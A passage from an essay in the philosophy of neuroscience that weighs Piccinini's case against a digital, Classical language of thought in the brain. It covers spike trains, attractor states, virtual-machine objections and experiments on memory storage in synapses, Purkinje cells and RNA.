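If the cold receptor fires only at step 0, the hot neuron fires at step 3. The cold neuron stays silent, because it needs the receptor to fire twice in a row. If a cold object stays on the skin, the cold neuron fires from step 2 onwards and the hot neuron stays silent.

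The formulas work only if a step means the same thing for every neuron. McCulloch and Pitts also assumed that the number of inputs needed to fire a neuron and the wiring of the network never change. They knew both assumptions were false. They thought a neuron's responsiveness depended on continuous changes in its threshold, which electrical and chemical conditions affect, and that learning permanently altered the network. They argued that any network that changes in these ways behaves identically to some fictitious unchanging network, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Their theory described what networks of neurons could compute, but left open how real neurons do it.

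McCulloch was bolder in *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, where he called the nervous system a logical machine "par excellence". Even there he made an exception for the sense organs, because the eye and the ear encode the intensity of a stimulus in the frequency of their impulses.

John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation in 1945 to describe the design of an electronic digital computer, but he came to doubt that the brain was one. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he compared the nerve impulse to a binary digit but pointed out that much of what happens in an organism depends on the chemistry of its blood. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), he granted that the nervous system has a "prima facie digital character", a phrase quoted in *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015). But in a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, he contrasted the brain's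 notation with that of arithmetic. Changing any digit of a numeral such as 134 gives a different number, whereas in the nervous system "the meaning is conveyed by the statistical properties of the message", so losing one spike in a hundred hardly changes the average rate.

### One spike train, several strings

Piccinini developed these doubts into a systematic argument in a 2013 paper with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, and he relies on that argument in his case against the Classical theory. They argue that a spike is all-or-none but not a digit, for three reasons. Spikes do not fall into fixed time slots. The properties of spikes that affect the rest of the brain are their rate and timing, both of which are graded. And spikes do not form strings with a definite first member, second member and so on.

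The problem with time slots appears when one writes a spike train as a string. Suppose a neuron fires at 3, 12, 18 and 34 milliseconds. An observer divides the recording into slots and writes 1 for each slot with at least one spike and 0 for each empty one.

| Slots | String |
|---|---|
| 10 ms wide, starting at 0 ms | 1101 |
| 10 ms wide, starting at 5 ms | 1110 |
| 5 ms wide, starting at 0 ms | 10110010 |

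Read as binary numbers, the three strings are 13, 14 and 178. The second 1 in the first string also records two spikes as if they were one. A computer's clock determines which division is correct, but nothing known in the brain does this for neurons in general.

A defender could propose slots one millisecond wide, so that each contains one spike or none, since a neuron can hardly ever fire twice in so short a time. But the observer would still be imposing the slots. If the receiving neuron responds in the same way to a spike at 12 ms and one at 13 ms, the string records a difference that has no effect on the neuron, and if it responds differently to spikes at 12.2 and 12.7 ms, the string leaves out timing that affects its response.

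Brain rhythms are a more plausible clock. Large groups of neurons become more and less excitable together, in some cases about 40 times a second, which would give slots of 25 ms. But these rhythms speed up, slow down and fade. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, the point in the cycle at which a cell fires also shifts gradually as an animal crosses a particular place. The position of a spike within its slot therefore carries information, whereas in a digital code it would make no difference.

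### Patterns that chance can explain

In the 1990s, some neuroscientists thought they had found something more like a code. They reported groups of three or four spikes that recurred with the same intervals, to the nearest millisecond. If these patterns did not arise by chance, they could serve as a set of distinct types, which is one requirement of a digital code.

In *Stochastic Nature of Precisely Timed Spike Patterns in Visual System Neuronal Responses*, Oram, Wiener and colleagues (1999) looked for these patterns in a monkey watching bars, gratings and photographs. They recorded 32 neurons in the relay between the eye and the cortex and 19 in the primary visual cortex. At least 60% of the spikes in the neurons' excitatory responses belonged to a three-spike pattern that occurred more than once in the same response.

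The researchers then asked how much the patterns revealed about which picture the monkey was seeing. In the visual cortex, the number of spikes carried 0.41 bits of information on average, and the number of repeating triplets carried 0.15. Together they carried 0.41, so the triplets added no information beyond the spike count. The triplets also added none in the relay station, where the figures were 0.36, 0.14 and 0.36.

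A rough calculation shows why the two measures are so closely related. Each of the two intervals in a triplet can take 25 values, from 1 to 25 ms, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 types. If a neuron fires 10 spikes at random over 200 ms, they form about 16 triplets, with an expected 0.2 or so matching pairs. Doubling the number of spikes to 20 gives about 125 triplets and about 12 matching pairs, more than 60 times as many.

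Earlier researchers had found more patterns in their recordings than they expected by chance. But their models assumed that the number of spikes per trial followed a Poisson distribution, and real neurons depart from it. Oram and colleagues built a model that used the actual number of spikes on each trial, followed the slow rise and fall of the firing rate, and otherwise placed the spikes at random. The model predicted almost exactly as many triplets as they had found, and of the same types.

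Piccinini cites this result as the end of the search for a digital code in repeating spike patterns. It is strong evidence against such a code in two early stages of vision, but weaker evidence against distinctive patterns in the brain areas used for reasoning or patterns spread over many neurons. It also shows that anyone who claims to find such patterns must carefully calculate how many would occur by chance.

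### Discreteness without digits

Other evidence, some of it about timing, suggests that neural signals are more discrete than is often assumed. Desbordes, Jin and colleagues (2008), in *Timing precision in population coding of natural scenes*, note that visual neurons can repeat their responses to within a millisecond when a stimulus drives them strongly, though they are less precise when it does not. Precision alone does not make a signal digital, however, since a graded quantity, such as a runner's time, can also be measured precisely.

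*Binary Coding in Auditory Cortex*, by DeWeese and Zador, reports a more striking case. They played short tones to anaesthetised rats and recorded the spikes of one neuron at a time. Of the neurons they could test, 59% fired either once or not at all in response to a tone. One neuron fired exactly once on each of 25 presentations of the same tone. If spikes came at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, the chance of exactly one spike would be at most 37% each time, and the chance of 25 in a row would be at most about one in 70 billion.

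Each of these neurons gives a binary response, so they come closer to digits than anything else in the recordings. But most of them sometimes failed to respond, and how often they fired varied with the pitch of the tone. Suppose that each of 100 such neurons fires with a probability of 70% for one tone and 60% for another. A later stage could distinguish the tones by whether about 70 or about 60 neurons fire. It could not rely on exactly which neurons fire, because that changes from one presentation to the next. The signal is therefore the proportion of neurons that fire, which is graded even though each neuron's response is all-or-none.

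These neurons could form a string if each neuron's location fixed its place in the string, as with computer wires that carry several bits side by side. Piccinini objects to a code based on location because activity at each location is graded and neighbouring groups of neurons blend into one another. The first objection does not apply to a neuron that fires once or not at all. The random failures are a greater obstacle, since a string in which many digits change at random is of little use unless something corrects it.

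Synapses also change in steps. Daniel O'Connor, Gayle Wittenberg and Samuel Wang reported in 2005 that individual synapses in slices of rat hippocampus switched abruptly between stronger and weaker states, and that the smooth changes physiologists usually measure are the sum of many such switches. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses in the hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each synapse to store 4.7 bits.

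A switch between two stable states could hold a binary digit if something could set it and read it. The figure of 26, by contrast, is an estimate of how many synapse sizes could be told apart given the noise, and synapses need not cluster at those sizes. In both cases the discrete quantity is the strength of a connection, which scales a signal as a weight does in an artificial network. The brain may also use connections, or molecules inside cells, as readable records, but that is a question about memory.

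### Analog, or something else

If neural signals are not digital, they may be analog. The philosopher Corey Maley thinks they are. He counts a representation as analog if its magnitude rises or falls with the magnitude it represents. Most people take "analog" to mean continuous, but Maley (2018), in *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, points out that engineers built analog computers with switches that made voltages jump from one level to another. A watch with ticking hands is also analog, though the hands move in steps.

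Maley illustrates the difference between digital and analog representation with the number 29. A digital computer writes it in binary, as 11101, and uses five separate voltages of 5, 5, 5, 0 and 5 volts. An analog computer can represent it with a single voltage of 29 volts. Neurons often seem to work like the analog computer. A cell may fire faster when a sound is louder or an elbow is bent at a greater angle, so one magnitude represents another. Although spikes are discrete, the representation is still analog because the firing rate increases with the loudness.

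Piccinini and Bahar define analog computers by their signals, which are continuous. A spike train consists of separate pulses, so by their definition it is neither a continuous signal nor a string of digits. They conclude that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation that needs its own mathematics. Piccinini's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* traces the idea to a 1950 conference, where participants argued about whether the nervous system was digital or analog and used those words in at least three senses. Pitts told them that the two were not opposites and that there was "a third between the two".

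The dispute is mostly about definitions. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini says he agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given how Maley defines "analog". Both reject the digital view, so either position would count against the Classical theory.

The difference matters more for what might replace that theory. A firing rate can rise and fall with loudness because loudness is a magnitude, but Ann and the meaning of "or" are not magnitudes, so a firing rate that represents them has nothing to rise and fall with. Analog representation, as Maley defines it, therefore suits perception and movement better than sentence-like thought. The vector codes in the previous section are neither digital nor analog in his sense. If the pattern (1, 2) stands for *dog*, then (2, 4) does not stand for more of a dog. A Nonclassical language of thought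 would probably need codes like these, in which graded numbers have arbitrary meanings.

Piccinini was also more cautious in 2021 than he is now. He wrote then that some neural representations might be digital or approximately digital, and that whether any are is "an interesting empirical question". The argument from rates and timing shows that typical neural signals are not digits. To show that no system in the brain uses digits, one must also rule out exceptions and the possibility that digits appear only when many neurons act together.

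### How a chip turns voltages into bits

Defenders of the Classical theory can accept everything said so far about individual neurons. They can reply that neuroscientists who find graded signals have learned how the brain implements its symbols, not whether it has any. Piccinini calls this the implementation objection.

Computer signals are also graded, which gives some support to the idea that graded neural signals could form a digital code. The voltage on a wire in a chip can take any value in its range and fluctuates constantly, but engineers use a combination of methods to get bits from it.

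Designers of digital circuits set voltage thresholds for 1s and 0s. In a common family of 5-volt chips, a gate treats any input of 2.0 volts or more as a 1 and any input of 0.8 volts or less as a 0. Its response to voltages in between is not guaranteed, so designers keep signals out of that range. The limits on outputs are stricter, with at least 2.4 volts required for a 1 and at most 0.4 volts allowed for a 0. The 0.4-volt difference between the output and input limits is called the noise margin. Interference can shift a signal by that much on its way to the next gate, and the gate will still read it correctly.

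Each gate also restores the signal. Suppose a 1 leaves a gate at 2.4 volts and loses 0.3 volts on every wire. After two wires it would be at 1.8 volts, which no longer counts as a 1. But a gate after the first wire that passes the value on would receive 2.1 volts and send out at least 2.4, so the loss never accumulates. This is why von Neumann could say that a digital multiplication comes out exactly right as long as every part stays within its tolerance limits, although none of the parts is exact. In an analog machine, each operation adds a little noise, which later operations pass on.

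A voltage that changes from 0 to 1 has to pass through the values in between. In most chips, a clock prevents this from causing errors by letting the memory elements read their inputs only after the voltages have had time to settle.

A physiologist who measured the voltages in a working digital chip would find noisy, graded signals on every wire. So graded signals at the lowest level would refute the Classical theory only if their variation also made a difference at every higher level. Piccinini accepts that engineers can build a digital code from many kinds of physical states, but he argues that this takes an enormous amount of careful organisation and that the brain shows no sign of it.

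### What the brain has instead

The brain does have some of these features. Neurons have thresholds, though the thresholds shift with recent activity and with chemicals that circulate in the brain. The nerve fibre also restores the size of a spike as it travels, so the spike arrives as large as it began. If neurons communicated only by whether a spike occurred, the fibre would be an excellent digital channel. But the fibre does not correct a firing rate that is slightly too high. Firing rate has no known noise margin, because a slightly higher rate usually has a slightly greater effect on the cells that receive it.

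The brain may have a way to restore the timing of spikes. DeWeese and Zador cite models in which a volley of nearly simultaneous spikes stays compact as it passes from one group of neurons to the next, provided that no neuron fires more than once per volley. The binary neurons they describe meet that condition, but nobody knows what role such volleys play in computation.

The brain's lack of a central clock matters less than Piccinini suggests. A digital system needs some way to make sure that its parts read a value only after it has settled. A clock is the usual way, but engineers have also built digital chips without one, in which each part signals to the next when its result is ready.

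Piccinini also argues that brains lack the precise wiring that digital computation requires. Brains are small-world networks, in which most connections are local but a few shortcuts keep every pair of points close together, and their connections are partly random. This is one of his weaker arguments. In 2001, Ramon Ferrer i Cancho and colleagues found that electronic circuits, including digital ones, are small-world networks too, so having this structure doesn't show that brains are not digital. The randomness would be better evidence, but only if it prevented groups of neurons from settling into reliable states.

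Those states are the best candidate for digits in the brain. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards and returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The simplest mathematical example with two attractors is a quantity x that changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³

If x is between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is positive and x grows until it reaches 1. If x is above 1, it shrinks to 1. Negative values move to −1 in the same way. The system therefore ends up in one of two states, and 0 is the threshold between them. It also has a noise margin, because a disturbance has to move x by more than 1 to flip it from one state to the other, and after a smaller disturbance x returns to the state it was in.

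The system also shows why clocks are useful, since a clock can make a later stage wait until the signal has settled. If one copy of the system starts at 0.1 and another at 0.8, they reach 0.26 and 0.96 after one unit of time, and a later stage could easily mistake these for different signals. After five units, they are at 0.998 and 1.000. The quantity is graded throughout, but a stage that waits long enough before reading it receives one of two values.

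Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues found something similar in mice in 2019. The mice had to remember briefly whether to lick left or right. During the delay, activity in a frontal region that plans movements converged on one of two end points, one for each direction. When the researchers briefly disturbed the activity with light, it usually recovered, but occasionally it went to the other end point and the mouse then licked the wrong way. This is what one would expect if the region restored its signals as a chip does, and the change in behaviour shows that the end points affected which way the mouse licked.

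However, many networks have continuous attractors, which hold graded quantities. For example, the neurons that track which way an animal is facing seem to have a ring of stable states, one for every heading. Nothing corrects small shifts along the ring, so the represented direction drifts.

Separate attractors are not enough for a Classical thought, which needs several digits in a definite order. The mice's frontal region held only one choice between two movements. Three groups of neurons with 100 separate attractors each could in principle hold any of the million thoughts in the earlier example of 100 people and 100 relations. But the group for the lover and the group for the loved would have to use matching states for Ann, and other circuits would have to copy a state from one group to the other whatever it represents. In the assembly calculus, simulated neurons can do much of this. Piccinini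 replies that the mechanisms in such models do not correspond to any known neural circuits, and that larger groups of real neurons seem to retain the graded character of their spikes. The attractors in the mouse experiment are an exception to his claim about larger groups, at least for simple choices. The categorical activity that other researchers have recorded in monkeys' premotor cortex is another exception, if its remaining variation turns out not to matter.

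### Virtual machines

Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper put a more elaborate version of the implementation objection to him. One pointed out that one computational architecture often implements another. The other suggested that vast populations of messy, graded neurons might together implement a virtual machine that processes discrete symbols according to rules. No neuron would need to be a logic gate, because the states of the whole population would correspond to the states of a Classical machine.

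Piccinini answers that a virtual machine consists of data and instructions arranged in a digital computer's memory, together with the execution of those instructions. For example, a phone can run a program that imitates an old games console only because the phone has digital memory, addresses for locating items in it, and a processor that follows stored instructions. Supposing that the brain runs a virtual machine in this sense assumes that it already has the architecture in dispute, so he concludes that the objection begs the question.

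This is a good answer to anyone who means "virtual machine" as programmers do, but the second reader explicitly described something broader, a higher level of organisation in a continuous system. In a chip, for example, transistors respond to voltages in a graded way, and engineers connect them into gates that handle bits. The gates work because of how the transistors are connected, not because a program makes the transistors behave digitally. If a program were needed, nobody could have built the first digital computer. A population of neurons could likewise have digital states without storing any instructions, and weak Classical LOT requires only circuits that encode and process digits.

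The broader reading is therefore not circular. But a defender who adopts it can no longer say that neuroscience is irrelevant. An observer can sort the states of any system into groups and call the groups digits, so the claim means little unless the groups behave like digits. Let D(x) be the digit that a neural state x is supposed to represent, and let N(x) be the state that follows it. For any two neural states x and y that receive the same input, the following must hold reliably:

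if D(x) = D(y), then D(N(x)) = D(N(y))

The next digit must be predictable from the present one without knowing which variant of the present digit the neurons are in. The equation with two attractors passes this test because every positive value leads to another positive value. Firing rates that gradually affect a decision fail it.

Neuroscientists can test this by disturbing activity within a supposed category and checking whether the next step changes, much as Inagaki and colleagues did in mice. Nobody has shown that a sequence of neural states in a reasoning task passes this test. There is some reason to expect approximate success when people follow instructions they have memorised. Piccinini himself allows that some neural systems might then approximate digital computation at a coarse level, and someone who does long division in their head has to treat every 7 as the same digit, however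 it comes to mind.

Another reader objected that existing methods may be too weak to find a Classical architecture even if the brain has one. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a microprocessor from an early home computer. They removed parts to see what stopped working, analysed the activity of individual transistors as if it were spikes, and looked for correlations between regions. The methods did not reveal the chip's organisation, which engineers know completely. Piccinini replies that other researchers had already reconstructed the same chip by examining it transistor by transistor, so sufficiently detailed methods do work. He adds that nobody should believe in a hidden architecture without evidence for it.

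His second point is fair, but the first makes his conclusion harder to defend. Nobody has examined a human brain in nearly as much detail as it took to reveal how the chip works. If only such detailed methods can reliably find a digital architecture, then the failure of cruder ones to find it is weak evidence that it is absent. Neuroscientists have shown that spikes are not the digits of a Classical code, and they have not found higher-level digits that could serve as words. Weak Classical LOT therefore lacks support but has not been ruled out. The moderate and strong versions require not only stable states but also a memory that keeps symbols separate from the circuits that process them.

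## Whether the brain has a memory that can be written, addressed and read

Piccinini's moderate and strong versions of Classical LOT need a store separate from the processors, like the one that kept "Ann loves Bob" at location 20 until the control component fetched it. Most neuroscientists think brains store information very differently. Several experiments suggest that their account is incomplete, but even if it is, that would not by itself show that the brain has a memory like a computer's.

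### Connections that both store and process

On the standard account, the brain stores what it learns in its synapses. When two connected neurons are repeatedly active together, the synapse between them grows stronger, often because the receiving neuron adds receptors and enlarges the dendritic spine, the outgrowth on which the synapse sits. The stronger synapse then changes how later signals travel. So the same connections both process signals and store what the animal has learned.

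A network that John Hopfield described in 1982 shows how such connections can retrieve a memory. Each unit is either on (1) or off (−1), and every unit connects to every other. To store a pattern, the network adds to each connection the product of the two units' values. Suppose four units store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), and a later cue sets them to (1, 1, −1, 1), with the last one wrong. The last unit's connections to the other three are −1, −1 and 1, so its total input is

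(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3

A negative total switches the unit off, which restores the whole pattern. This is retrieval by partial content, in which the cue is part of the memory and the connections supply the rest.

An address doesn't need to resemble what it retrieves. Location 20 could hold a sentence about Ann today and one about whales tomorrow, and the control component would fetch either in the same way. A computer can also store the number 20 inside another record, and so refer to the sentence there without copying it. It can change one record without affecting the others, whereas storing a new pattern in Hopfield's network alters the connections that hold the old ones. If the patterns are random, such a network can store about 0.14 of them per unit before they corrupt one another. At that rate, a bird that had to remember 30,000 caches would need more than 200,000 units,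 which is not many for a bird's brain. Similarity is a bigger problem than capacity, because the memories of two worms buried near each other on the same morning would be similar patterns, which tend to merge.

One solution is to give each memory an arbitrary label, or key, and store the link between the key and the content. Smolensky's tensor product can do this, with the key in place of the role and the content in place of the filler. Selmaan Chettih, Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues reported in 2024 that chickadees, which also hide food, seem to have such keys. Whenever a bird hid a seed, a small set of neurons in its hippocampus fired in a combination specific to that event, and a similar combination fired when the bird retrieved the seed. Hiding seeds at the same site on separate occasions produced different combinations, so the combination labelled the event and not just the place.

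A label of this kind functions partly as an address. But the birds were at the site when the pattern returned, so the surroundings may have served as a partial cue. The system would be more like a computer's memory if a bird could store new content under an old label, or use the label in planning without any reminder of what it stands for.

### A cell that learns an interval

Gallistel argued that synapses cannot hold facts in a readable form. The best evidence that a neuron can hold a fact in some other way comes from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps time movements. If a touch on the paw always comes 300 milliseconds before a threat to the eye, an animal learns to blink just as the threat is due. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum control the timing. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second, which inhibits the neurons that would produce a blink. After training, the touch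 makes them pause, which lets the animal blink.

The usual explanation is that the timing arises outside the Purkinje cell. The cell's main inputs come from granule cells, and *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) describes models in which different granule cells respond at different delays after the touch. In these models, learning only has to change the synapses of the granule cells that are active at the right moment.

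Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this by bypassing the granule cells in ferrets whose forebrains they had disconnected. They replaced the touch with electrical stimulation of the parallel fibres, through which granule cells reach the Purkinje cell, and the threat with stimulation of the climbing fibre, a single strong input that wraps around the cell. The input therefore had no pattern of delays from which learning could select, yet the cells still learned to pause at the right time. The cells also kept pausing when a drug blocked inhibition from neighbouring neurons. Johansson and colleagues concluded that the timing mechanism is inside the cell.

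Later analysis made the pause look even more like the reading of a stored value. In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) examined individual trials instead of averages. The pause was a single unusually long gap between spikes, and both its start and its end came later when the trained interval was longer. From trial to trial, an early start did not predict an early end, which they interpret as two separate readings of the same record. One volley of input was enough to trigger the pause. According to *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* (2023), the pause stayed the same whether the test stimulus lasted 17.5 or 800 milliseconds.

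But a cell can time an interval without storing a number, as an hourglass does. Nothing in a three-minute hourglass would let another device add its three minutes to five. Majoral, Zemmar and Vicente (2020), in *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell*, explain the timing with a calcium store inside the cell, whose behaviour other chemical pathways can adjust. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, place the mechanism back in the synapse, though not in its strength. Under either model, the cell could reproduce an interval without making it available to any other process. Gallistel's argument requires a value that the brain can combine with others, but the experiments show only that the cell pauses.

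The cells also learn slowly. In one recording, a clear pause appeared after about 250 pairings, which took more than an hour at 15 seconds per trial. A jay remembers a cache after hiding food there once.

In *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro*, Gornov, Moulin and Johansson (2026) produced similar learned suppression of firing in slices of mouse cerebellum, where drugs are easier to control. This extends the finding to another species, but Johansson's group did both experiments. A systematic review, *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (2026), concludes that no single mechanism explains the learning, and that Purkinje cells may store the memory, time the response, regulate its expression or share these functions with other parts of the cerebellum.

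### Memories that outlast synapses

If synapses hold a memory, reversing the changes that learning made in them should erase it. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, tested this in *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its siphon, a small spout, when something touches it. The withdrawal normally lasts a second or two, but after a series of electric shocks to the tail, a light touch can trigger one that lasts nearly a minute, even days later. This prolonged response is called long-term sensitization.

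They first grew pairs of sensory and motor neurons in dishes and applied five pulses of serotonin, which has the same effect on the neurons as the shocks. A day later, the number of contacts between the neurons had risen to roughly 180% of the original. They then gave some pairs one more pulse as a reminder, followed by anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. By the next day, these pairs had fallen to 124%, close to the 109% of untreated pairs, while pairs given the drug without the reminder stayed above 190%.

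The neurons lost about 68% of the new contacts, but they also lost 56% of the original ones and grew others. Even in trained pairs that kept a higher total number of contacts, about half of the new ones and a third of the originals vanished within a day. The neurons seemed to regulate how many contacts they had without preserving particular ones.

The same kind of treatment removed sensitization in living slugs. In 11 of them, the average withdrawal fell from 54 seconds to 5. Three more rounds of shocks brought it back to 57 seconds, although three rounds had no lasting effect on untrained slugs. So the treatment had left some trace of the original training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the memory may have stayed intact, with synapses only expressing it, or that the treatment may have erased the memory but left something that made relearning easier. They suspect that the trace consists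 of chemical marks in the cell nucleus that affect which genes are active.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the researchers counted contacts in dishes but tested memory in intact animals. The memory trace could have survived in some of the slug's many other synapses. The reversal in the dish is better supported. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* (2018) reports that three laboratories found that the connections returned to their original strength.

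Evidence that the nucleus stores memory is mixed. In *Role of protein synthesis and DNA methylation* (2017), Pearce, Cai and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that blocking the enzymes that attach one kind of chemical mark to DNA eliminated an established memory. But *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization* (2026) reports that most of the changes in gene activity caused by learning disappear before the slug's memory does. If the nucleus does store the memory, it must do so through the few changes that last, or through marks that have little effect on gene activity until something triggers them.

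Mice can also lose many synapses without forgetting. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026), Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues put trained mice into a state like hibernation. More than half of the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared and neurons fired about 70% less, according to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026). Afterwards, the mice still froze in the place where they had received shocks and found food in a maze.

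However, this result does not favour storage inside the cell body. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* describes a comparison group of mice that the researchers kept under long anaesthesia and gave a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. Those mice also lost many synapses but, unlike the hibernating mice, they forgot. In the hibernating mice, the surviving synapses included clusters in which one neuron's terminal touches several spines. The researchers conclude that the arrangement of a few synapses matters more than the overall size or number of synapses.

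### Recalling a lost memory with light

In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's team at MIT separated the strength of synapses from the pattern of connections. They modified mice so that neurons in part of the hippocampus made a light-sensitive protein if they were active during a particular experience. These neurons are called engram cells, after the engram, the physical trace of a memory. The mice received shocks in a chamber and then an injection of either anisomycin or salt water.

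The next day, the mice that had received anisomycin froze much less than the others when they returned to the chamber. A day later, the researchers put all the mice in a different chamber and shone light on the engram cells. Both groups froze, and to the same extent, even though the drug had prevented the usual strengthening of the engram cells' synapses and the growth of extra spines. The engram cells in the drugged mice still tended to connect to engram cells in the next region of the hippocampus. The team proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses help natural cues to retrieve it.

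The light worked somewhat like an address, because it retrieved the memory without resembling the chamber. But the experimenters supplied the light, after labelling the right cells. This would be evidence of an addressable memory only if the mouse's own brain selected those cells by some arbitrary label.

Later work also suggests that anisomycin left more of the synaptic change intact than the original experiment implied. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) gave nine mice salt water, eight anisomycin, and seven anisomycin plus a second drug that blocks protein production. When they used light to stimulate connections from the hippocampus to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, the first two groups froze, as in the 2015 experiment, but the third did not.

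Kim and colleagues did not measure the synapses of the third group. They base their explanation on the same laboratory's *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation* (2026), which found that one injection of anisomycin stops synapses between engram cells from growing but mostly lets new ones form. Blocking protein production for six hours prevented both, and light no longer brought back the memory. On this explanation, the mice in 2015 could still recall the shocks because they had formed new synapses, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that memories are stored inside cells.

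The pattern of connections may not fully explain how the brain stores memory either. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a later stage of the hippocampal pathway. Neurons that had been active during learning were not much more likely to connect to each other than to other neurons, but many had developed terminals that each touch several spines, like the terminals that survived hibernation.

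Researchers also disagree about whether amnesia of this kind involves any loss of storage. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (2022) points out that a second dose of the same type of drug just before the test can restore the memory. The animal may remember best when its body is in the same state as just after learning. If so, these experiments reveal more about which cues help recall than about where the brain stores the memory.

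### Transferring RNA between animals

The most surprising evidence for molecular storage comes from the laboratory that did the work on *Aplysia*, and it involves RNA, a molecule that cells copy from DNA, partly to carry instructions for making proteins and partly to regulate genes. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained slugs with tail shocks, extracted RNA from their nervous systems and injected it into untrained slugs. A day later, the seven slugs that received this RNA kept their siphons withdrawn for 38 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for seven slugs that received RNA from untrained slugs.

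The effect seemed to depend on chemical marks on DNA. When the researchers also injected a drug that blocks these marks, seven recipients withdrew for 1.4 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for three that did not get the drug. In dishes, RNA from trained slugs made sensory neurons, but not motor neurons, fire more readily, which matches the effect of training. The RNA did not significantly change the average strength of synapses, although 5 of 32 more than doubled in strength.

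Scientists have reason to be cautious about such results. In the 1960s, several laboratories reported transferring memories between flatworms or rats, but many others failed to replicate the effect. Bédécarrats and colleagues had better controls and a well-understood reflex, but their groups were small, and the finding needs independent replication. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), a review co-written by David Glanzman, who led the experiment, calls the finding the strongest challenge so far to the synaptic theory.

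Even if the effect is real, the RNA may not have carried a memory in the sense Gallistel needs. Sensitization makes a slug more responsive in general, so the RNA may only have switched on a state that any slug can enter, as a hormone might. A stronger test would be to train one group of donors to expect a shock after one signal and another group to expect it after a different signal. If the recipients then feared the signal their own donors had been trained on, the RNA would have carried specific information.

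### Numbers and computations in RNA

Gallistel thinks that molecules inside neurons store numbers. RNA is a natural candidate because it satisfies Piccinini's definition of a digital code. It consists of four types of unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and U, in a definite order, and cells can reliably tell them apart. If A stands for 0, C for 1, G for 2 and U for 3, a strand can spell out a number in base 4. An interval of 300 milliseconds would be CAGUA:

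(1 × 256) + (0 × 64) + (2 × 16) + (3 × 4) + 0 = 300

Each nucleotide stores two bits, so a strand of three holds six bits, more than the 4.7 that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse, and takes up a tiny fraction of the space.

The neuroscientist Hessameddin Akhlaghpour went further in *An RNA-based theory of natural universal computation* (2022), which argues that RNA could also carry out computations. He used combinatory logic, in which computing consists of rewriting strings according to a few fixed rules. One rule deletes an item, so that K *x y* becomes *x*. Another swaps two items, so that C *x y z* becomes *x z y*. If *x* is *loves*, *y* is *Ann* and *z* is *Bob*, then

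C *loves Ann Bob* → *loves Bob Ann*

The rule works the same way for any names. A handful of such rules is enough to compute anything a Turing machine can compute.

In Akhlaghpour's scheme, short RNA sequences serve as symbols. Enzymes recognise them, cut the strand nearby and join the pieces in a new order. Complex expressions also need brackets to show which items belong together. RNA can provide these by folding, because matching sequences at the two ends of a group stick to each other. In the most plausible versions, the enzymes need only cut and join strands at fixed distances from particular sequences, and cells already contain enzymes that cut and join RNA.

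This proof of principle shows that known kinds of chemistry could support even strong Classical LOT, but it does not show that any cell has enzymes that follow these rules. The scheme also does not need numbered locations, one of the usual requirements. The strands are the memory and the enzymes are the processors, and an expression itself determines what happens to it next.

Most of the difficulty lies in connecting such molecules to the rest of the brain.

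- Writing. Neural activity does affect RNA. It switches on certain genes within minutes, and the experiments on engram cells used those genes to label neurons. But this produces more copies of sequences that the genome already contains. There is no known mechanism that could turn a gap of 300 milliseconds between two signals into a strand that spells out 300.
- Addressing. A jay that wants one cache has to reach one record out of thousands. The brain would need to select the right neuron, and the neuron would need to find the right strand among all its other RNA.
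- Reading. The Purkinje cell is the best example, since a receptor on its surface can trigger the learned pause. But nobody has identified the molecule that holds the interval. To set a course between two caches, a jay would also have to bring two stored positions together in a form that one operation could subtract.
- Control. Something has to determine which strands to use, in what order, and where the results should go. It would also have to coordinate these chemical reactions with spikes that last about a millisecond.

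A defender can fairly reply that few neuroscientists have looked for such mechanisms, so the failure to find them is weaker evidence than it would be after a long search. The molecular proposal therefore remains possible, but so far it offers a good storage material without the mechanisms needed to use it as a memory for thought.

### Molecules that support synapses

Molecules could be essential to memory without storing symbols. Most proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks, so a synapse that keeps its strength for years needs something to guide its repair. A lasting chemical mark in the nucleus might control how many contacts a neuron maintains. This would explain why the neurons in Chen's dishes replaced their contacts while keeping the total steady. The mark might even have a few discrete settings, but they would regulate the number of contacts without representing Ann.

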